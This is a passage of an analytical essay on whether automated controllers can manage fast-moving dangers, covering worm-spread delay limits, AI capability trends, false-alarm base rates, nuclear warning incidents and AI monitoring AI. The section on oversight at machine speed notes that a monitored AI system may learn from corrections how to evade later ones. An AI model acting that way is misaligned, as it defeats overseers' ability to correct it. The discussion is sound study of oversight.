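These figures are somewhat too strict for the real Code Red. In the paper's formula, β is the probe rate times the share of internet addresses that are vulnerable, or 10 × 360,000/2³² per second, so the simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes, while the real one took 37. At the real speed, all the limits would be about 2.7 times longer, which gives 53 minutes for blacklisting and over five hours for filtering. People might have met the filtering limit if they already had a filter and permission to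 install it.

Filtering enough of the network was as hard a problem as reacting quickly. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at three quarters of customer networks still let the simulated Code Red infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected networks, mostly large internet providers, held it under 5 per cent because so much traffic passes through them. But a worm sending 100 probes a second infected at least 18 per cent even when the 100 best-connected networks filtered it and reacted in less than a second. Those networks covered about 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines, and the worm spread over the remaining paths.

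A rough calculation explains why so small a gap is enough. A worm at 100 probes a second doubles about every 83 seconds. If filters remove 99 per cent of its successful probes, it doubles about every 2.3 hours instead, and a day still contains ten doublings, enough for one infection to become a thousand. (The real leaks are not spread evenly, so this gives only the scale of the problem.)

The simulations provide good evidence for automatic blocking and for deploying it almost everywhere, but less evidence about who should control it. A hundred providers could each run their own filters and share signatures. Moore and colleagues call for extensive cooperation among providers, without proposing a single operator. They also observe that a central authority for installing repairs would need a level of trust that did not exist. The need for near-universal coverage is still a problem for a decentralised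 defence, because a few providers that refuse or delay can undermine it for everyone. A central controller would solve this problem only if it had authority over the providers that would otherwise refuse.

### How much delay a controller can tolerate

The link between delay and loss of control is more general than worms. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems by measurement and correction, gives it an exact form. Suppose that a quantity *y* measures how far a system is from where its operators want it, and that *y* grows at rate *a* when they leave it alone. They correct it in proportion to a reading that is τ old:

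d*y*/d*t* = *ay*(*t*) − *ky*(*t* − τ)

With no delay, any correction stronger than the growth (*k* greater than *a*) brings *y* back to zero. If there is a delay, a strong correction keeps responding to old, high readings after *y* has come down, so it overshoots, then corrects the overshoot too late, and the swings get larger. A gentler correction can tolerate a longer delay before this happens, but it exceeds the growth by a smaller margin.

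Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that no choice of *k* works once *a*τ reaches 1. For a given *k*, the longest workable delay is

arccos(*a*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²)

If the correction is twice as strong as the growth, the limit on the delay is 0.60/*a*. As *k* falls towards *a*, the limit rises towards 1/*a* but never reaches it. Since a quantity growing at rate *a* doubles every 0.69/*a*, the delay must be under 1.44 doubling times. That is 53 minutes for the Code Red worm and 12 seconds for the Slammer worm.

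The 53 minutes is the same as the blacklisting limit adjusted for the real Code Red because both come from the same condition. If blacklisting an infected machine takes a time τ, the machine infects about βτ others before the block takes effect. The outbreak dies out if that number is below one, so the growth rate times the delay must be less than 1. For the simulated worm, this gives a limit of 19.9 minutes, and the simulations found 20.

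A controller that works only right up to the limit would be useless in practice, because a small error in its model would make it unstable. For COVID-19, Casella (2020) estimates in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* that a reasonable safety margin requires *a*τ below 0.156, so the delay must be under about a quarter of the doubling time. The same limit would be 8 minutes for Code Red and 2 seconds for Slammer.

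But the bound applies only when the controller keeps adjusting its effort to the latest reading. In China, Italy, France and Britain, COVID-19 cases were doubling every four to six days just before the full lockdowns, and measures took 9 to 12 days to affect reported cases. In all four countries, the delay therefore exceeded the limit of 1.44 doubling times. Casella argues that trying to hold infections at a chosen level by tightening and loosening rules, a policy he calls mitigation, was likely to fail. The lockdowns did not rely on this continual adjustment, and he estimates that they brought the number of people each case infected below one in all four countries, though only just in Britain.

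A lockdown works despite the delay because it removes the growth altogether, so nobody has to fine-tune it while waiting for results. Even so, Italy's active cases rose to eight times their number at lockdown before they began to fall, and France's rose to ten times. Such a rise is bearable for a disease caught early, but a delayed response would be no help if the first attack did all the damage.

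If a measure stops an outbreak's growth immediately, the time available to use it is how long the outbreak takes to grow from the size at which somebody notices it to the largest size that is safe. Suppose defenders notice a worm at 100 machines and can tolerate infection of 1 per cent. For Code Red, that limit is 3,600 machines, which the worm would reach after 5.2 more doublings, or a little over three hours. Slammer would reach its limit of 750 machines in 25 seconds. A well-prepared team might respond within three hours, but no team could respond within 25 seconds, even if it had agreed every detail beforehand, because people would still need to read the alarm.

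#### Prediction and its price

A controller can also exceed the 1.44 limit by predicting. Kunisch and Rodrigues give their controller an estimate of what the system's state will be when the correction arrives, instead of a past reading. With a good enough model and a known delay, this can stabilise systems that proportional correction cannot. Casella also says that no theorem extends his limits to every possible policy.

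Even with prediction, a long delay can greatly amplify errors. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses the example of a person balancing a stick on a hand. The person reacts about 0.3 seconds late, which is tolerable with a long stick but much less so with a short one, which falls faster. The paper shows that, in the worst case, measurement errors are multiplied by at least e^(*a*τ), whatever the controller, where *a* is the growth rate and τ is the delay. This equals 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the delay. With Code Red and a two-hour delay, the factor is about 9. With Slammer and a five-minute delay, it is over 30 billion, so the prediction would be worthless.

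The worms therefore support a limited version of premise 1. An incident in software can spread too fast for any human response, in which case only an automatic measure or an earlier precaution will help. But Slammer carried no destructive payload and did its harm by clogging networks. Things that have to move or grow in the physical world are usually slower. Even at its fastest, COVID-19 took days to double, about 25,000 times as long as Slammer.

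For dangers that double in days, faster sensing would often be more useful than automatic action. Much of the delay in responding to COVID-19 came from waiting for symptoms, tests and reports. But faster reports would not be enough on their own. Casella estimates that halving the delay would raise the number of new infections per case that a government could safely manage from about 1.1 to 1.2. When the virus was uncontrolled, each case caused about 4.

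### How fast a technology develops

AI currently has the most closely watched measures of development speed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives them tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) describes the growth in time horizons as a steady exponential, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original series as four months. That is fast for a technology, but more than a million times longer than Slammer's doubling time.

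The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low. At one doubling every four months, an error of that size would shift forecast dates by only about five months.

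However, the same proportional increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of very fast growth in the time horizon may partly reflect a range in which longer tasks are not much harder.

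Work outside a test is also messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that AI manages far shorter tasks in that work than the benchmarks suggest. He adds that the length of task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's evaluators have also moved towards less tidy tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in their full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, AI systems designed tests for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful.

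There is also some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying the AI company Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with people still in charge. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds large caveats. METR thought the true speed-up in well-defined tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and its index covers work that is easy to check. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders must take much of the finding on trust.

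### Why a doubling capability is not a doubling harm

METR's four months describe a test score, so putting them into the delay bound doesn't show that regulators have less than six months to respond. In the worm equation, each infected machine is both a unit of harm and a cause of further infections. A longer time horizon is neither of these, and how much harm follows from it depends on what people do with the system, which defences they meet and whether the defenders have the same tools.

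Harm may also rise much more slowly than the score for a while, and then much faster. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system that completes each step half the time would succeed overall in about 3 per cent of attempts. If its success rate on each step rose to 90 per cent, it would succeed in 59 per cent of attempts, about nineteen times as often, although the rate for each step had less than doubled. But a defence that reliably blocked one step would stop the attack, however much the system improved at the other four. A smooth capability curve is therefore a poor guide to when a disaster will happen, and could lead people to expect one too early or too late.

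The rise in AI capability may matter most through its effect on incidents. In principle, owners had about a month to repair their machines between the publication of the flaw that Code Red used and the outbreak, and six months with Slammer. If AI helps attackers write an attack within hours of learning about a flaw, slow repair will no longer be a realistic alternative to automatic defence. If it helps defenders find and repair flaws first, attackers may never get the chance to use them. Both uses draw on much the same skills, so we can't tell from a rising capability score which side gains more. AI agents have already been involved in several serious hacking incidents in 2026, including one at the software company Hugging Face in July.

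### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Laws change much more slowly than AI scores do. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and it took a little over three years to enter into force, in August 2024. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in three years. The nuclear test ban treaty has still not entered into force after thirty years. Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant call this gap between new technology and the rules for it the *pacing problem*.

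Speed is only part of the difficulty, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not know enough about its harms to tell what to change. By the time the harms are plain, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. Automated monitoring could help with the first problem if it revealed harms sooner, but it would not help much with the second, because detecting a harm sooner does not make firms less dependent on the product that causes it.

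The dilemma also applies to automated controllers. A worldwide system for policing dangerous technology would itself be a new technology, and people would come to rely on it before they had discovered all its faults. Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they can easily correct later. This advice does not rule out automated control, but it favours a filter that each provider can switch off over a system that everyone must keep running.

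The pacing problem supports automated action much less strongly than the worms do. A law that takes a long time to pass can still give a regulator power to act quickly, and companies can change their plans in days. Four months is plenty of time for a person to read a report and make a decision, but it may not be enough for people to agree. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in AI development after the hacking incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. They had all had time to consider the question, and faster automation would not have made them agree.

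## Whether an automated controller can tell threats from false alarms

Premise 3 of the necessity argument is that automated systems can reliably detect and stop dangers. A fast response helps only if it is correct, and a filter that mistakenly blocks a hospital's traffic does more harm the faster it works. Two results from control theory set minimum conditions for any controller, human or machine.

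### How many responses, and how much information

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the *law of requisite variety* in 1956. Roughly, a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. Suppose a computer network can suffer a worm, a broken machine or a sudden rush of customers. Its controller can block a port, switch to a backup or add capacity, and each response fixes only one of these problems. A controller that lacks one of these responses can't fix the corresponding problem, however quickly it acts.

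Ashby's law of requisite variety assumes that no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. With 12 disturbances and three responses, a controller can therefore produce the desired outcome for at most three of the disturbances. Real controllers often avoid this limit by using a blunt response that works against many disturbances. For instance, disconnecting the whole network stops every worm, but it also cuts off customers.

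The controller must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. If a worm and a rush of customers both appear only as heavy traffic, having a separate response for each doesn't help. Ashby's law is about how many responses a regulator has, not how fast it acts, although Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, cites Ashby as requiring a regulator to match the system it regulates in both complexity and speed. The need for speed comes from the delay bound, a separate condition, and a controller can meet either one while failing the other.

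The *data-rate theorem*, which control theorists such as Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved in the early 2000s, concerns systems that drift away from their target unless something corrects them. If an error grows by a factor of *a* at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ *a* bits of information per step to control it. Suppose an operator knows only that a reading lies somewhere in a range 8 units wide, and the range doubles to 16 before the next correction. A one-bit message, either "upper half" or "lower half", narrows it back to 8, which holds the uncertainty steady. If the range triples to 24, one bit narrows it only to 12, and the uncertainty keeps growing. Two bits identify the right quarter and narrow the range to 6, so the uncertainty shrinks.

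To stabilize a system that grows continuously, a controller needs at least one bit of information per doubling time. For the Slammer worm, that would have been only one bit every 8.5 seconds, which a telegraph could have carried. Getting correct data is harder. A yes-or-no sensor that is wrong at random 11 per cent of the time supplies at most half a bit per reading, and one that is wrong at random half the time supplies no information.

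Both results assume a measurable target, such as the number of infected machines, rather than something like a person's intention to build a weapon. The response must also be strong enough. If a problem grows by 10 per cent an hour and the controller can remove at most 50 units an hour, the controller cannot stop it growing once it exceeds 500 units, even with perfect information.

The remaining assumption, that the set of disturbances is fixed, is doubtful even for a system with one narrow task. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, watches for missile attacks. Between October 1979 and June 1980, its warnings led senior officers to hold emergency conferences over a falling rocket body, a stray test program, a Soviet training launch and a faulty electronic component. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the audit office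 of the US Congress, warned that false indications of launches could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Bostrom's general protection against future inventions would have to handle a far wider range of disturbances.

### One correct flag in a thousand

When a danger is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon watches 8 billion people, of whom one in a million, or 8,000, are plotting mass destruction. It flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The system would then flag 7,920 plotters, miss 80, and wrongly flag about 8 million other people, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct.

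If each flag led automatically to an arrest, the police would hold about 1,010 innocent people for every plotter, ten times the ratio Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept. Suppose instead that a person reviews each flag, judges correctly 99 per cent of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the machine's.

| | Automatic arrest | Arrest after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters arrested | 7,920 | 7,841 |
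| Plotters missed | 80 | 159 |
| Innocent people arrested | 8 million | 80,000 |
| Correct arrests | 1 in 1,011 | 1 in 11 |

Review removes nearly all the false arrests, but it can't find any of the 80 plotters the machine missed, and it lets another 79 go. That is almost certainly a good trade if the most one attacker can do is destroy a building. But if one attacker can start a pandemic that kills billions, neither the 80 plotters missed without review nor the 159 missed with it is tolerable.

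If the 8 million false flags were a year's total, reviewing them would be manageable. It would take about 8,900 people, at two hours a case and 1,800 working hours a year. If the machine made that many mistakes every day, it would take more than 3 million people. Even with the yearly total, the average reviewer would see about 900 people a year and fewer than one real plotter, so reviewers would get little practice at recognising real plotters.

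The error rates are assumptions, and they would be hard to check. To show that a detector catches 99 per cent of plotters rather than 90 per cent, its makers would need to test it on hundreds of known plotters, but there have not been hundreds of people who tried to destroy civilisation.

How likely a threat must be before a controller should act depends on the action. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is correct, *B* the harm prevented by acting on a real threat, and *C* the harm done by acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. When one flag in a thousand is correct, *B* must be about a thousand times *C*. Briefly interrupting someone's internet connection could easily meet this condition, though a long prison sentence often would not.

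Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, designed an automatic response with a deliberately low *C*. Detectors for unknown worms have to look for odd behaviour and therefore raise many false alarms. If a flagged machine stayed blocked until a technician had inspected it, healthy machines might wait for hours. Their system blocks a suspicious machine at once, if possible only on the port that is behaving oddly, and releases it after a short time even if nobody has looked at it. If the detector flags a free machine λ times a minute on average and each quarantine lasts *T* minutes, the machine spends this share of its time in quarantine:

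λ*T* / (1 + λ*T*)

Suppose the detector flags an infected machine after one minute on average and a healthy one after 500 minutes, and each quarantine lasts four minutes. Quarantine then blocks infected machines 80 per cent of the time and healthy ones 0.8 per cent of the time, or about 11 minutes a day. The worm spreads at about a fifth of its former speed. At that rate, Code Red would have needed two days instead of nine hours to infect a tenth of its victims, so technicians would have had much longer to repair machines.

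Because each mistake does so little harm, the operators can also make the detector more sensitive and catch more infections. But the method only slows a worm down, and it works only for reversible actions. A company that makes DNA could use it to hold a suspicious order for a day, but a government could not use it for a missile launch, which cannot be undone.

### Missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

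Nuclear warning systems have dealt with rare threats and frequent false signals for decades. After a series of false alerts in the American system, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it and reported their findings in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites look for the heat of missile motors, and radars then track the missiles. Because the two methods depend on different physical effects, one can check the other. The satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also pick up natural events that resemble one. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about signals or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases, none of them an attack, went on to a *threat assessment conference*, which brings in more senior officers.

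#### The test program of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) writes that the signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles were unmistakable. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts in a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and reported first 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

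By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data were live for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. Another page from the National Security Archive says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Its headline says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which conflicts with the other accounts.

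According to the National Security Archive, the data behind the false alarm came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. The Archive calls the newspaper story, that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's inquiry could not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million to avoid running tests on the live system.

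#### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, says the count quickly jumped to 200. Missiles from submarines would have arrived in less than the half hour that land-based missiles take. In less than two minutes, the command had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

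All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, it took 32 minutes to end the conference, and by then an airborne command post in the Pacific had taken off.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed an attack.

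Engineers then added an automatic check to catch the error if it happened again. It did on 6 June, when the screens showed 2,000 missiles. The check failed to stop the false message, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. After that, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. The military also told the duty officer at Strategic Air Command that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the sensors before the crews were alerted.

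The two alarms show that checking a second source helps when that source does not repeat the same error. In 1980, officers could spot the error by comparing screens, because the chip corrupted each message differently. In 1979, the screens agreed because they all repeated the same false data. Only the sensor data, which had not passed through the faulty part of the system, gave independent evidence. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who judge whether an attack is happening to stay separate from those who respond to it.

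#### The Soviet warning of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to alert his superiors, according to Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022). He had only minutes to decide, and he judged the warning to be false. He later explained that his training had taught him to expect a massive attack, not one of five missiles, according to Russia Matters. He also distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The more reliable ground radars, which could have detected the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

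An analysis on armscontrol.ru suggests that clouds reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensor. Soviet engineers had chosen the original viewing angle to avoid unwanted sunlight, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite could line up in a way that allowed this reflection. The analysis describes this explanation as speculative, but reports that the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit the following year as a backup.

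#### How much the false alarms prove

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the machines' warnings, but GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The people on duty made good decisions, but a machine that acted only if both satellites and radar detected an attack would also have rejected all three alarms. An automatic retaliation system without such a rule might have launched in 1979. The cases therefore support requiring independent evidence, and allowing enough time to wait for it, at least as strongly as they support relying on human judgment. People could also notice nonsense that nobody had written a rule for, such as 220 missiles that had supposedly landed without anyone hearing them.

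The cases also don't show how often human judgment would fail. Even if people got such alarms wrong half the time, three in a row would still end well one time in eight. If one had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he thought the warning would have gone up the chain of command if one of his colleagues had been on duty. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms could have gone worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time.

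These episodes also provide no evidence about the opposite mistake, dismissing a real attack, because none took place. Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss a genuine launch of five missiles. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real warning.

### What a human veto is worth

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people often make poor supervisors of machines. Designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. They also leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. Operators lose their skill through lack of use, yet have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. People also cannot pay attention for long to a screen on which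 almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) later tested how people use automated advice. They gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. People with the aid missed problems it didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when it was contradicted by other instruments they knew to be reliable. On the monitoring task, people without the aid did better. This tendency to rely too much on a machine is called *automation bias*, and professionals have it too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though they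 had the information they needed to catch the problem.

If the reviewers in the surveillance example accepted 55 per cent of the machine's false flags, they would approve the arrest of 4.4 million innocent people, instead of 80,000. This is only an illustration, since a cockpit is very different from a police office. Reviewers who saw a thousand false flags for every real one might well dismiss nearly everything instead, because people's trust in a machine tends to depend on how often it is right. NORAD's crews had plenty of practice doubting their system because it gave them thousands of signals to explain away.

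This suggests that improving the machines can weaken people's ability to oversee them, as the World Economic Forum article argues more generally. People keep the skill to oversee a system by doing the work themselves, but a better system takes over more of that work. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. The article reports that AI systems' scores on a set of doctoral-level science questions rose from 39 per cent to about 94 per cent between 2023 and 2026, while human experts score about 65 per cent. It infers from this that overseers are falling behind faster than in any earlier wave of automation.

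The test scores show that the machines improved, but they do not measure whether the overseers got worse, and the example of the lawyer is hypothetical. Results can also improve while oversight weakens. If a machine makes mistakes in 10 per cent of cases and its overseer misses a fifth of them, 2 per cent of cases go wrong. If a better machine makes mistakes in 1 per cent of cases and a complacent overseer misses four fifths of them, 0.8 per cent go wrong. That is an improvement for most purposes, but not if the remaining mistakes are the catastrophic ones that the overseer was there to catch.

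The article recommends that organisations make overseers practise without the machine, as pilots do, and test whether the overseers can overrule it. Both measures are sensible, but they maintain skill only at tasks that people can still do, and no amount of practice will let a person check thousands of decisions a second.

### Oversight at machine speed

Some writers conclude that machines must do the overseeing. Rohde argues that rules written in advance and investigations held afterwards were designed for a slower world. When an AI agent makes thousands of decisions in milliseconds, he thinks oversight has to work continuously while the system runs. SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) proposes that people set the rules and limits, while one AI system monitors another and passes serious problems to them. Its author, Emre Kazim, is co-chief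 executive of Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But he also says that no AI system should monitor itself, and that people should be able to inspect and reverse the monitor's actions.

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, agrees that people cannot keep up but rejects automated monitoring as the remedy. It argues that companies deploy unreliable systems and, when human reviewers fail to catch the errors, blame a shortage of oversight. The companies then buy automated monitors built on the same kind of AI and use the monitors' clean reports to justify deploying more systems. The monitor may share the blind spots of the system it watches, and that system may learn from each correction how to avoid the next one. On this view, the only lasting remedy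 is to make the underlying systems reliable.

A monitor can miss many more mistakes if it shares a blind spot with the system it checks. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 mistakes and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those it can recognise. If it can recognise them all, 100 get through. If half the mistakes come from a weakness that both systems share, the monitor misses all 500 of those and 50 of the rest, so 550 get through. A company that tested the monitor only on mistakes it can recognise would still believe it caught 90 per cent.

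But the post overstates its case. Its main evidence is that lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American firm, filed briefs citing cases invented by AI. The author calls this conclusive proof that human review cannot work. One firm's failure shows that careful people can miss such errors, but not that they usually do. A machine could also easily catch these errors by looking up each case in a legal database. That check would not share the AI's weakness, just as the NORAD sensors did not share the faulty chip. The objection therefore applies mainly to monitors that resemble the systems they monitor, and much less to simple, independent checks of verifiable facts.

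Whether oversight needs to run at machine speed also depends on who controls the speed of the activity being overseen. Slammer's victims could not slow the worm down, but a bank that uses an AI agent to move money can let it work quickly on payments that are easy to reverse and make it wait for a person before making any others. The bank would lose some business by waiting, and the Futurium author expects no company to accept that loss voluntarily, because its competitors would not. If so, a bank might slow down only if its rivals did the same.

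## Coordination failures between institutions and what automation could repair

Those banks would all gain if they slowed down together, but none wants to go first. Governments face a similar difficulty, and its most destructive form is war. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops rational leaders from reaching it.

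Suppose that states A and B both claim a territory worth 100 points, that A would win a war for it 60 per cent of the time, and that each side would lose 10 points from the fighting, whichever wins. On average, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 points to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 points is better for both than war. Such a range exists whenever fighting causes losses, the two sides agree on the odds and they can split the territory as they like.

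Fearon thinks that two obstacles, private information and commitment problems, explain most of the failures. A dispute might also concern something that nobody can split, such as a throne, but he finds this less convincing because states can usually compensate the loser or draw lots. (Drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result, which is again a problem of commitment.)

### Private information

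Now suppose A believes it would win 75 per cent of the time, while B puts A's chance at 45 per cent. A expects 65 points from war and B expects 45. Together they expect 110 points, but the territory is worth only 100, so no division satisfies both. They could try to compare their evidence, but each gets a better deal if the other overestimates its strength. A weak state would therefore make the same claims as a strong one, so neither side has much reason to believe the other's claims.

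Some honest evidence is also dangerous to reveal. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without helping an enemy find them. The paper is about whether competition will push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as Assadi thinks happened when farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers. A world government or a strong advantage for defence could prevent this. The other possibility is close cooperation between separate powers, which Assadi suggests technology may make easier even if those powers still want different things.

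To address the problem of private information, Assadi suggests *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. AI assistants might also help leaders foresee the results of their choices, and reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could show how determined a leader is. But Assadi warns that technology might favour deception instead.

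Automation could therefore ease the problem, but mostly for facts that someone can measure. A cryptographic proof can show that a file lists 400 missiles, but someone still has to check that the file matches what is in the silos. A leader's willingness to fight is even harder to verify, because the leader may not know it until a crisis comes.

### Commitment problems and free riding

Two states that agree on all the facts may still fight if neither can rely on the other's promise. In the first example, B might accept a lasting division of 60 points to 40. But suppose control of the 60 points would strengthen A enough to win a later war 80 per cent of the time. War would then be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 points to B, and A could demand nearly everything else. B does better to fight now, for an expected 30 points, than to accept 40 that A may soon reduce to 10. Both would prefer a permanent division,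 but A cannot bind itself to keep one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems like this contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI.

Automation has more to offer in enforcing commitments, because software can carry out a commitment after the party that made it no longer wants to. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing environmental treaties should place large deposits with a third party, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. If a country could gain 20 points by cheating but would lose a deposit worth 50 if caught, it would do better to comply as long as the chance of detection was above 40 per cent. Software could hold the deposits and pay them out, though somebody must still establish whether a country cheated.

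*Free riding* is a different problem, in which a party benefits from a common effort without contributing to it. For example, suppose ten states can each spend 10 points on preventing pandemics, and each contribution is worth 2 points to every state. If all contribute, each gains 20 − 10 = 10 points. If nine contribute and one doesn't, that one gains 18. If all ten withhold their contributions for this reason, they gain nothing.

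People sometimes solve this without machines or a central authority. Assadi recounts how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They monitored the spots themselves, which was presumably not hard, since a fisher who found another boat in the day's spot knew at once who had broken the rules. Satellites and automatic sensors might make cheating as visible where nobody is close enough to notice it. A deposit of more than 8 points would then make it unprofitable for any of the ten states to join the agreement and cheat.

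However, it would not affect a state that never joins, which would still get 18 points. The members could write a treaty that takes effect only if all ten sign, so that a state gains nothing by staying out. The nuclear test ban treaty has such a rule, which is why it is still not in force. The rule removes the free ride by giving every state it names a veto. Automation can therefore reduce free riding among members, but it does not solve the problem of getting states to join.

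### Automated negotiation

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very rapid progress in AI, describes six tools in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Three of them bear directly on these obstacles. In the first, each party explains what it wants to an AI delegate, which reads the relevant documents, asks about anything unclear and chooses a bargaining strategy. A neutral mediating system then questions the delegates or the parties and searches for deals that everyone would welcome. It can receive confidential information without passing it on. Each delegate returns with a proposal and explains why it could not get more. The parties themselves decide whether to accept.

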